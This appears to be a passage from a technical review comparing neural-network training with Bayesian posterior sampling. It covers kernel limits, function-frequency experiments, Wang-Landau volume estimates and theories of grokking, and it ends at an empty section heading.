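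In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derive such kernels at infinite width under the mean-field scaling. Because their posterior allows for noise, they must also multiply the training loss by N so that the prior doesn't outweigh the data. In the noiseless two-layer linear case, their equations reduce to the quadratic for q above. With three hidden layers and the same unit-length targets, the equations give kernel strengths of 1.38, 1.91 and 2.63 along the targets, from the first layer to the last.

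They also analyze two kinds of training. The first is Langevin training, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. If it runs long enough, its weights are samples from a Bayesian posterior. The second is gradient flow with weight decay and no noise, which leads to a different adaptive kernel. Lauditi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 5,000 neurons to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each theory matched the networks trained by the method it describes. With enough data, both adaptive kernels had lower test losses than the fixed kernels, but with little data the fixed kernels could be slightly better.

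So an infinitely wide Bayesian network can outperform the NNGP even when the path of training plays no role. But the experiment does not test whether noiseless training and the posterior produce the same function, because each kernel was matched to its own kind of network.

The NNGP is also a special case in other calculations. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), conditioning on data reweights the distribution of each neuron even at infinite width. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) compares a similar theory with posterior samples from networks of 128 neurons and finds that the fixed-kernel description gives much broader fluctuations.

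### Parities again

Sparse parities are a harder test, because fixed kernels learn them poorly. Göring and colleagues used Langevin training on two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons. The networks learned almost nothing about the parity until the training set reached a critical size, and then their test error fell quickly, while the NNGP improved only gradually.

The theory attributes the jump to a competition between the prior, which favours small weights that point in all directions equally, and the data, which favour neurons that correlate with the target. With enough examples, the symmetric state becomes unstable and neurons align with the relevant inputs. A simple version of the theory, in which each neuron responds only to the average of the others, predicts roughly when this happens but greatly underestimates the improvement afterwards. The theory matches the measured learning curves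 once each input is given its own adjustable prior variance.

This is good evidence that a finite network's posterior can learn features for parities. However, Langevin training also follows gradients, so if a run had not yet reached equilibrium, its features could come from the path it took during training. The theory makes that less likely, since it describes only the equilibrium and still predicts a jump. The study did not compare Langevin training with ordinary gradient descent.

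### When the sampler gets stuck

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. A random "teacher" network labels random inputs, with some noise, and a "student" network of the same architecture learns from the labels. The student's prior is the distribution the teacher was drawn from, so averaging the student's predictions over its posterior gives the lowest possible expected squared error. The hidden layers are about as wide as the input dimension d, and the number of examples grows as d², in proportion to the number of weights.

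With one hidden layer and relatively little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Above a critical amount of data, its neurons begin to align with individual neurons of the teacher, which Barbier and colleagues call specialization. Neurons with large output weights align first. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies teachers whose output weights fall off as a power law and finds a series of such transitions as the data increase. If the i-th weight is proportional to 1/i, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of neurons learned. A posterior can therefore also learn a function in stages, as the amount of data increases rather than as training proceeds.

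The finite posterior also has lower error than kernels here. Barbier and colleagues sampled it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to propose large moves, and started the sampler near the teacher. The error implied by the samples was lower than that of a model with fixed random features and about three times as many parameters.

Starting near the teacher turned out to be important. From random weights, the sampler quickly found the unspecialized solution and stayed there. When the output weights took only a few possible values, the time it needed to escape grew exponentially with d, even where the calculation gives the specialized solution nearly all the posterior mass. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, also got stuck on a plateau. (With Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialization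 is hard to reach.)

The teacher is statistically just like another posterior sample, so an average of s samples has (s + 1)/s times the squared error of an average over many samples, or twice that error for a single sample. With ReLU neurons, Adam's error plateaued at the level of a single sample from the stuck sampler. A student with 500 hidden neurons learning from a teacher with 100 did about as well as an average of five samples. With tanh neurons, however, a single network trained by Adam did almost as well as the full average. Barbier and colleagues suggest this is because the stuck network then behaves like a linear model, for which ordinary optimizers can match the Bayesian average.

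They interpret the ReLU results as evidence that Adam is approximately a Bayesian sampler. That seems too generous, because Adam resembles a sampler that has failed to reach the posterior. Where the specialized solution dominates, Adam and such a sampler both miss the functions that exact sampling would return. The claim about which solution dominates comes from the replica method, which is not rigorous, although its predictions closely match the simulations.

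Much of this literature adopts the working assumption that the posterior and training agree. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) describes Bayesian networks as a commonly used proxy for networks after long stochastic training, and *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that the two typically generalize comparably well. Their average errors may often be similar, but that isn't evidence of which function training selects.

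### Changing features without improving them

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue against treating the amount a network's features change as the reason it beats a kernel. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, which is how far the internal representation moves, from the quality of the features, which they measure by how much lower the network's test error is than its NTK's.

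They checked by shuffling the labels, which leaves nothing useful to learn. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed about as much during training with shuffled labels as with true ones. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, the true labels produced a larger change once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and had little effect on the test error. Measures based on the last layer's features also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

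Feature learning still matters for staircases, where the trained networks outperformed their NTKs by orders of magnitude once they had more than about a thousand examples. But the size of the change in a network's kernel doesn't reliably indicate how well the network generalizes, since a small change can be enough to generalize and a large one can occur when the network only memorizes. So even if a posterior's features moved as much as a trained network's, we couldn't infer much about whether the two generalize alike.

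### A test that could separate the explanations

A decisive comparison would use one finite network with one scaling of its weights, and the distribution of starting weights would also be the prior. Some networks drawn from that distribution would be trained by gradient descent, others would be sampled from the posterior for the same training set, and both groups would be tested on the same new inputs. If single posterior samples beat the NNGP by as much as single trained networks do, the finite network is enough to explain the advantage. If only the trained networks beat the NNGP, the advantage comes from gradient descent. Weight decay and noise need care, because adding either to only one side changes which networks count as good fits.

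The sampler also has to reach the posterior. Guess and check is guaranteed to do so, but it is practical only for small training sets. Larger ones need Monte Carlo chains. To test whether the chains have mixed, one can start some from random weights and others from trained networks, or from the teacher if there is one. If they still give different predictions after a long run, at least some of them have not mixed. In that case, agreement between the random-start chains and gradient descent may only mean that both got stuck in the same region.

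## Experiments that measure both distributions

Mingard and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020, using the NNGP posterior instead of the finite network's posterior. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They trained a million copies with SGD, stopping each one after the first epoch with no training errors, and drew a million samples from the NNGP posterior.

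Of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions distinguishable on the 100 test images, the same few tens took up 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. Their frequencies under the two procedures usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is close, given that posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a factor of ten still matters a lot for predicting which function the next training run will produce. The agreement also held, somewhat more loosely, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

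### Where the frequencies differ

The two procedures had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws but only 97.7% of the training runs. The other 2.3% of runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws. Any one of these functions might be a little too rare to show up, but SGD over-produces them as a group. The total probability of everything a sample missed is commonly estimated by the share of draws whose result occurred only once. If the percentages cover every draw, at most about 1,300 posterior draws had such a result, one for each shared function plus the 400 draws outside them. The missed functions then have an estimated total posterior probability of at most about 0.13%, and SGD reached them at least 17 times as often.

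The disagreement was much larger when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that both procedures found still held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of them. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. They argue that training follows the posterior only when some functions have vastly more volume than others, and that label noise makes the volumes less unequal. Part of the gap may come from the method, because their posterior for squared error assumes Gaussian noise and so tolerates small misfits, while training had to fit every label, including the wrong ones.

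Changing the training settings also changes the optimizer distribution, but not the posterior. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and gave the most common functions nearly the same frequencies as at batch size 128. But with squared-error loss, larger batches generalized better. The choice of optimizer had smaller effects. Adam and Adagrad gave similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

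The agreement persisted with longer training. Adagrad networks that continued for 64 passes after fitting the data had an average error of 1.53%, slightly below the NNGP's 1.61%, while SGD networks that stopped training as soon as they fit the data had 1.88%. The two sets of networks differed in both optimizer and length of training, so either or both could explain the difference in error.

Mingard and colleagues call all of these effects second-order, which is fair for their question of why networks generalize at all. A batch size that more than doubles the error rate matters more if the question is which function a network has learned.

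### Functions too rare to sample

A million draws are too few to reliably estimate the frequency of a function whose probability is much below one in a million. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions are far rarer than that, so nobody knows whether training and the posterior give them similar probabilities. Mingard and colleagues estimated posterior probabilities for functions with up to 100% test error by flipping test labels at random and calculating the probability of the result. They couldn't measure how often SGD finds such functions, and only conjecture that the same pattern holds.

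Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed. An equally detailed comparison on 200 images instead of 100 would take about 10¹² trained networks.

The experiments with cross-entropy loss also could not detect functions that the posterior favours but training does not find. For squared error, Mingard and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, but for cross-entropy they calculated the posterior probability only of functions that the optimizer had found. The calculation relies on an approximation called expectation propagation, and they suspect that its errors explain why the two distributions match less closely for cross-entropy.

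### Guess and check on 16 images

Guess and check samples from the finite network's own posterior, but only for tiny training sets. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that its test accuracy is comparable to SGD's when there are few training examples. They concluded that generalization doesn't depend on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, making them far larger than usual. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, but guess and check stayed about the same.

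Large weights produce large outputs, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes once an output is large and correct. If the correct class leads by 20 units, for example, the gradient with respect to that lead is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. SGD therefore stops almost as soon as it has fitted the examples, with the decision boundary still close to some of them. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change any label. The posterior over labellings is therefore the same at both scales, while the optimizer's distributions are very different. As in matrix factorization, only the distribution from unusually large initial weights resembles the posterior.

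Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that already classified all 16 images correctly, which they had found by guess and check. SGD improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks looked no different from those trained in the usual way. This is strong evidence that gradient descent leaves the typical part of the fitting region even when it starts there.

SGD's more demanding objective can't fully explain why its networks have higher test accuracy than those from guess and check. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the boundary moves away from the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any network that gets the labels right. Peleg and Hein compared the networks using a normalized loss, which ignores the scale of the weights and is low when the images are far from the boundary. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had about the same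 range of normalized losses as those from guess and check, but they still had higher test accuracy at equal normalized loss.

Increasing width generally helped only SGD, much as in the matrix factorizations of Alexander and colleagues, and did not make networks more likely to fit the data by chance. Adding layers consistently hurt guess and check, while SGD either got worse or stayed about the same.

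### The Wang-Landau method

Randomly drawn weights rarely fit a larger training set, so measuring weight space requires another method. Physicists have used the Wang-Landau method since 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy. Pakman and colleagues use it to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, in networks where each weight is 1 or −1.

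The method takes a random walk through the weight settings. If g were known, one could make the walk visit each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q), and it would then spend equal time at every pair of accuracies, however rare. Since g is unknown, the method begins with an estimate of 1 for every pair and corrects it along the way. Each step proposes flipping a few random weights and accepts the new setting with probability

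min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the new accuracies. It then multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at e, or about 2.718. Common pairs get more visits, so their estimates grow until the walk stops favouring them. When the visits are nearly even, the method replaces f with its square root, resets the visit counts and continues with finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f had fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

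Suppose that networks with 75% test accuracy are e⁵⁰ times as common as networks with 80%. Random draws would produce about 5 × 10²¹ networks with 75% accuracy for every one with 80%. With f = e, about fifty extra visits to the more common accuracy are enough for the walk to start visiting both equally often. The method still takes a lot of computation. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps for each of several walkers covering overlapping ranges of accuracy. Visiting accuracies equally often also doesn't guarantee that a walk has reached every separate region of weight space with a given pair of accuracies.

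### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

The values of g at perfect training accuracy show the posterior distribution of test accuracy, given a uniform prior over the binary weights. This distribution has a sharp peak, so a typical posterior sample has a test accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this distribution with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient methods on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their base network had 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 neurons. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden neurons.

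The table gives test accuracies in per cent, first for a typical network that fits the data and then for full-batch gradient training.

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
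| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Training does better than sampling in every comparison, but the gap usually shrinks as the data increase. For the base network on MNIST, it falls from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The main exception is the deeper network on MNIST, where the gap grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. With mini-batches, the gap also widens slightly over that range for this network and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases are mostly small compared with the variation among training runs, which is often four or five points.

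Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this, since the correlation between their two distributions was much tighter with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

However, the accuracy gaps make the evidence for a fading advantage look stronger than it is, because they tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST with 30 examples, a typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as a trained one (error rates of 71.5% and 41.3% for the base network). With 600 examples, it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio does fall, from 1.7 to 1.4.

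Trained networks may not become more typical of the posterior with more data. The peak in the distribution of test accuracy also gets sharper, so a gap of 13 points at 600 examples could be as improbable as one of 30 points at 30 examples. Pakman and colleagues measured g only in a window ten points wide around the peak, and most of the trained networks lie outside it.

As in the binary perceptron, restricting the weights to two values could cause some of the difference between trained and typical solutions. The difference might be smaller in a similar network with continuous weights.

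### Small networks where sampling does as well

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found nearly the opposite with continuous weights. They explored weight space with a relative of the Wang-Landau method that uses simulated molecular dynamics, and measured entropy (log volume) at each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the networks that took up the most volume at a low training loss generally did as well as or better than networks trained to the same loss by SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical networks that fit the training data generalize very well on a toy problem with points arranged in spirals. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage for high-entropy networks on tasks where trained networks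 generalize long after they fit the training data.

The amount of data can't fully explain the conflict. Pakman and colleagues suggest it as the explanation because Yang and colleagues used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. But Yang and colleagues' MNIST test used only 250 training images, and with 300 images Pakman and colleagues still found full-batch training ahead by 8 to 17 points.

The networks differ far more than the datasets do. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, about 1.4 per training image. Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250 weights per image when trained on 300 images. A network with few spare weights has less room for solutions that fit the data but generalize badly. The advantage of typical networks also faded when Yang and colleagues increased the width to 1,000, and the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*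 (2026), reports that it is more pronounced in narrower networks. Width therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as data. However, the studies also differ in the type of weights and in whether they require low loss or only correct labels. An experiment that varied the number of weights and the number of examples separately, with everything else fixed, could settle this.

### Equal accuracy, different functions

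If training and sampling give different average accuracies on the same finite network, their distributions over functions must differ. But the distributions can also differ when the averages match, so Yang and colleagues' results don't show that SGD samples the posterior. There are 4,950 ways to make exactly two errors on 100 images with two classes, and each is a different function. Two networks with 88% accuracy can disagree on up to 24% of the test inputs. A density of states such as g(A, Q) groups together all networks with the same two accuracies, however much their answers differ.

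Mingard and colleagues also drew ten million functions from the NTK's description of infinitely wide training. Their average error was 1.69%, which is closer to SGD's 1.88% than the NNGP's 1.61% is. Yet the NTK reproduced SGD's functions less well than the NNGP did. 34% of the SGD runs ended at functions that the NTK draws never produced, compared with 2.3% for a tenth as many NNGP draws. The NTK put much of its probability on a single function with two errors. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate is responsible, but they had not established this.

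### The chance of drawing a trained language model

In a network with millions of weights, researchers cannot sample either distribution well enough to count functions. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the prior probability of a region around one trained network. The region contains the weight settings that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line along which the predictions change little. They measure the change on held-out data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, and allow at most 0.01 nats.

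The method picks random directions and measures how far one can move in each before crossing the limit. In high dimensions, a few very long directions contribute nearly all the volume, and random directions almost always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions in which the loss is flat, using statistics that the Adam optimizer already collects. This raises the estimates greatly, but they are probably still too low.

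For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimate is much too low, or many trained weights have values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution, or both. Counting equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space doesn't make up for this, because reordering a layer of a thousand neurons gives about 10²⁵⁶⁷ copies of the same function, which reduces the exponent of 360 million by only about 2,567.

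The total prior probability of all the networks that predict text equally well could be as small as this number, so it doesn't show that training departs from the posterior.

Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two image classifiers is more informative. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for fitting the training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region of parameter space, as expected if networks that generalize badly take up less volume, but its region was the larger one for much of training.

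They think the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions with curvatures 1 and 4, gradient flow reduces these spreads to 0.135 and 0.0003 by time t = 2, a ratio of about 400. Under a posterior dominated by the data, the ratio would be 2. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to that region's prior probability, even if it doesn't sample correctly within the region.

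To test this, they propose estimating the prior probability of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This probability is almost exactly P_OPT, and one could compare it with the volume of the region where training ends.

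## Experiments on grokking

In Mingard and colleagues' main comparison, training stopped as soon as a network fitted its data. On some tasks, a network has learned the wrong function at that point. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks that fitted their training examples within a thousand steps but did little better than guessing on new examples for about a hundred thousand more steps. The networks eventually learned the underlying rule almost perfectly. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking". It matters for Bayesian accounts of training because the training data, and therefore the posterior, stay the same throughout the delay.

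### Filling in a table

Each task was a table of results for an operation on two numbers, such as addition modulo 97, which gives the remainder when x + y is divided by 97. Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a number meant only from the equations that contained it.

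The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used division modulo 97, which for nonzero numbers is the same as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network trained on a random half of the equations, about 4,700. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million. This run did not use weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Most of the paper's other runs did, and on one task, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples to generalize as those trained with most of the other changes tested.

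The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Networks never generalized on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### What a delay implies

Since the posterior is fixed, the optimizer distribution can't match it both before and after the network generalizes. If training ends up sampling the posterior, the natural explanation is that the memorizing networks have not reached it yet. In that case, volume in parameter space determines which function training ends at, and the delay reflects only how quickly training gets there. If the path of training determines the function instead, changing only the path could permanently change which function the network learns.

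A two-state model shows how much the time of measurement matters. Suppose that generalizing networks hold 99.9% of the posterior, but every training run memorizes first and then has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of switching to generalization. Switching back is a thousand times less likely, so in the long run 0.1% of runs memorize, which matches the posterior. About 90% of runs still memorize after 10,000 steps, 37% after 100,000 and 0.1% after a million. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 steps would therefore conclude that training and sampling usually disagree, even though they agree after a million steps.

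But training can also move away from posterior sampling during the delay before generalization. In the two-weight model, the run that started at (1, −1) ended at (1.4, −0.8), an exact posterior sample that gives −0.8 on the new input (0, 1). If the correct answer there is positive, adding weight decay of strength 0.001 produces such a delay. With half the squared error as the loss, the model fits its one example by about time 2, but the weights then drift slowly along the line of solutions. The second weight, which is the model's output on (0, 1), is 0.4 − 1.2e^(−0.001t) and becomes positive only at about t = 1,100. The model therefore generalizes long after it fits, by moving from a posterior sample towards the posterior's peak.

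*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in overparameterized linear regression with weight decay, and bounds the delay. It also shows that suitable training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

### Efficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that grokking with weight decay involves competition between two circuits, mechanisms inside the network that compute its output. One memorizes the training examples and the other implements the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. The memorizing circuit develops faster, but if the generalizing circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

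A memorizing circuit must store each additional example, while a generalizing circuit already gets it right. To use invented numbers, if memorizing took 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the general rule took 150 units in total, the two would be equally efficient at 1,500 examples. Below this critical size, training should favor the memorizing circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 by training networks on the full addition table and then continuing on a small part of it. Below a certain size, the networks lost the rule and their test accuracy fell to near zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened. A network can also end up using both circuits. In 200 runs with training sets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six finished with middling accuracy.

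The reversal is good evidence that the final function can depend on the data rather than on training history, because these networks already fitted every example in the smaller training set and still moved to a different function. However, Varma and colleagues note that the critical dataset size is well below the smallest dataset on which earlier studies had seen grokking. For sizes in between, history still matters in practice, because a network that starts with the rule keeps it, while one that starts from random weights may memorize for longer than anyone is willing to train it.

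It is also unclear whether more efficient circuits occupy more volume in parameter space. Under the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, an efficient circuit gives the posterior a higher peak, but a typical posterior sample could be far from that peak.

### From early biases to late ones

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a sharp delayed transition occurs in smooth networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. The weights start at a large scale α, and weight decay has a small strength γ. At first, the network can fit the data with hardly any change in the direction of its weights, so it behaves like a fixed kernel. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights as αe^(−γt). At about

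t = (log α)/γ

they are too small for this to continue, and training moves towards a solution with the smallest possible weights, or the largest margin in classification. (Strictly, the theorem guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for such a solution.) Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, while doubling the initial scale adds only 0.69/γ.

One of their examples is a 97 by 97 multiplication table, a rank-one matrix. A matrix factorization trained on 5% of the entries fitted them in about ten steps but took about a million to learn the rest. The early kernel solution fills every missing entry with zero. The late solution, if it is globally optimal, has the smallest nuclear norm, so here too grokking leads to the posterior's peak, which is not necessarily a typical sample.

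The late bias does not always help. In a classification problem designed to suit the early bias, test accuracy first reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%, a pattern Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) showed that the change from fixed to learned features can cause grokking without weight decay. The main task was learning the square of an unknown linear function of D inputs. The kernel given by the initial weights needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features can succeed with far fewer. With an intermediate number of examples, the network first fitted the data approximately using its initial features, and generalized later when its neurons aligned with the direction of the linear function.

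They could control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the network fit the data with small changes to its weights, so the features change late and the delay is long. With a small constant there is no delay. The same adjustment made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Like the scale of the weights in Peleg and Hein's experiments, this constant would not affect guess and check for a classifier. (The comparison isn't exact, because Kumar and colleagues also subtracted the network's initial output.)

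In these experiments the overall size of the weights grew during training, which is evidence against a purely norm-based account of grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives such an account, attributing grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. It used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, so the size of the weights clearly can affect grokking. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes its causal role as unclear.

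### Other models and no weight decay

Lyu and colleagues found that a network trained without weight decay still learned modular addition perfectly, but more gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the network converges quickly to the kernel solution, then drifts slowly towards the solution that learned features give. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simpler setting that also shows grokking without weight decay. When the model has barely enough capacity to fit the data, small leftover contributions from irrelevant features can delay or prevent good test accuracy, even after the weight on the useful feature is nearly right.

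Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, as well as in Bayesian neural networks, and could induce it by adding input dimensions with spurious information.

Grokking can occur in Bayesian models because people usually fit them by gradual optimization. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) analyzes a linear model whose exact posterior is a known Gaussian. Fitting a Gaussian approximation to that posterior step by step still produces separate timescales for training and generalization. The delay in this case is the time the approximation takes to reach the posterior.

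### Does the posterior favour generalization?

The two-state model assumes that generalizing networks occupy most of the volume. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues tested this for a one-layer transformer, using half of each arithmetic table modulo 67 as training data. They estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy with a molecular-dynamics version of the Wang-Landau method, as did Yang and colleagues.

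For x + y and x² + y, the most common networks at a low training loss generalized far better than networks trained to the same loss by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. With more training, the AdamW networks eventually generalized equally well. For x³ + xy² + y, which the trained networks never learned, the most common networks did not generalize either. These results support the view that volume predicts the outcome of training, even when it is a very poor predictor partway through.

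Zhang and colleagues also found no dip in volume between the memorizing and generalizing networks. They compare grokking to glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle, and it then relaxes slowly. Training similarly reaches a low loss too fast, then moves slowly because the gradients there are small. Their account conflicts with an earlier one by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which the network has to cross a barrier between two stable states. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement.

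The missing dip is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis reduces a huge weight space to only two numbers. Networks with middling test accuracy could be plentiful but hard to reach from the memorizing ones. The sampler also followed gradients of the test accuracy, which ordinary training can't do. It measured volume uniformly within chosen limits on the weights, not under the distribution of starting weights.

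Two further experiments did not depend on the shape of this landscape. When Zhang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights at 30, grokking largely disappeared, and AdamW stayed close to the most common networks throughout. They also built WanD, an optimizer designed to find large volumes using only the training loss. It learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the size of the weights rose to about 175, so large weights don't prevent generalization. However, WanD is sensitive to its settings and has been unstable near the end of training.

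Barriers can cause delays in some models. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* deliberately traps linear networks in states of low accuracy. SGD noise eventually pushes them out, after a time that grows exponentially with the barrier's height relative to the noise. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, also models grokking as random motion, and Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, tested a similar law for the rate of escape. But Kumar et al. and Lyu et al. both produced grokking with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, so random escape can't be the general explanation.

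The spread of delays across random seeds could help distinguish the two mechanisms. If networks escape at a constant rate, the standard deviation of their waiting times equals the mean. Networks that drift steadily should generalize at similar times if they start alike.

### The learning coefficient

Another way to estimate posterior mass comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings give the same or nearly the same output. Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

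V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip with an area proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A smaller λ therefore means more volume close to the minimum. With n examples and a training loss of L at the minimum, the posterior mass of the region is roughly proportional to exp(−nL − λ log n). Between two regions with equal training loss, lowering λ by 10 multiplies the mass by n¹⁰, apart from constants.

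Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked λ in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. The estimate, averaged over 100 random seeds, peaked and then fell as test accuracy rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. They estimated λ from the training data alone, so its fall is not just another measure of test accuracy. The fall is consistent with the networks moving towards a region with more volume, although λ describes only the surroundings of one solution, not the total volume of all similar ones.

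Their formulas support that account less convincingly. With 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give λ = 80,896 for a typical generalizing solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution, which is the opposite of the claimed order. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing range is calculated with the first layer frozen. Cullen and colleagues also allow for generalizing networks that effectively use fewer distinct neurons, but such a network would have to use fewer than about 340 for its λ to fall below the upper end of the memorizing range.

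### Observations that separate the two views

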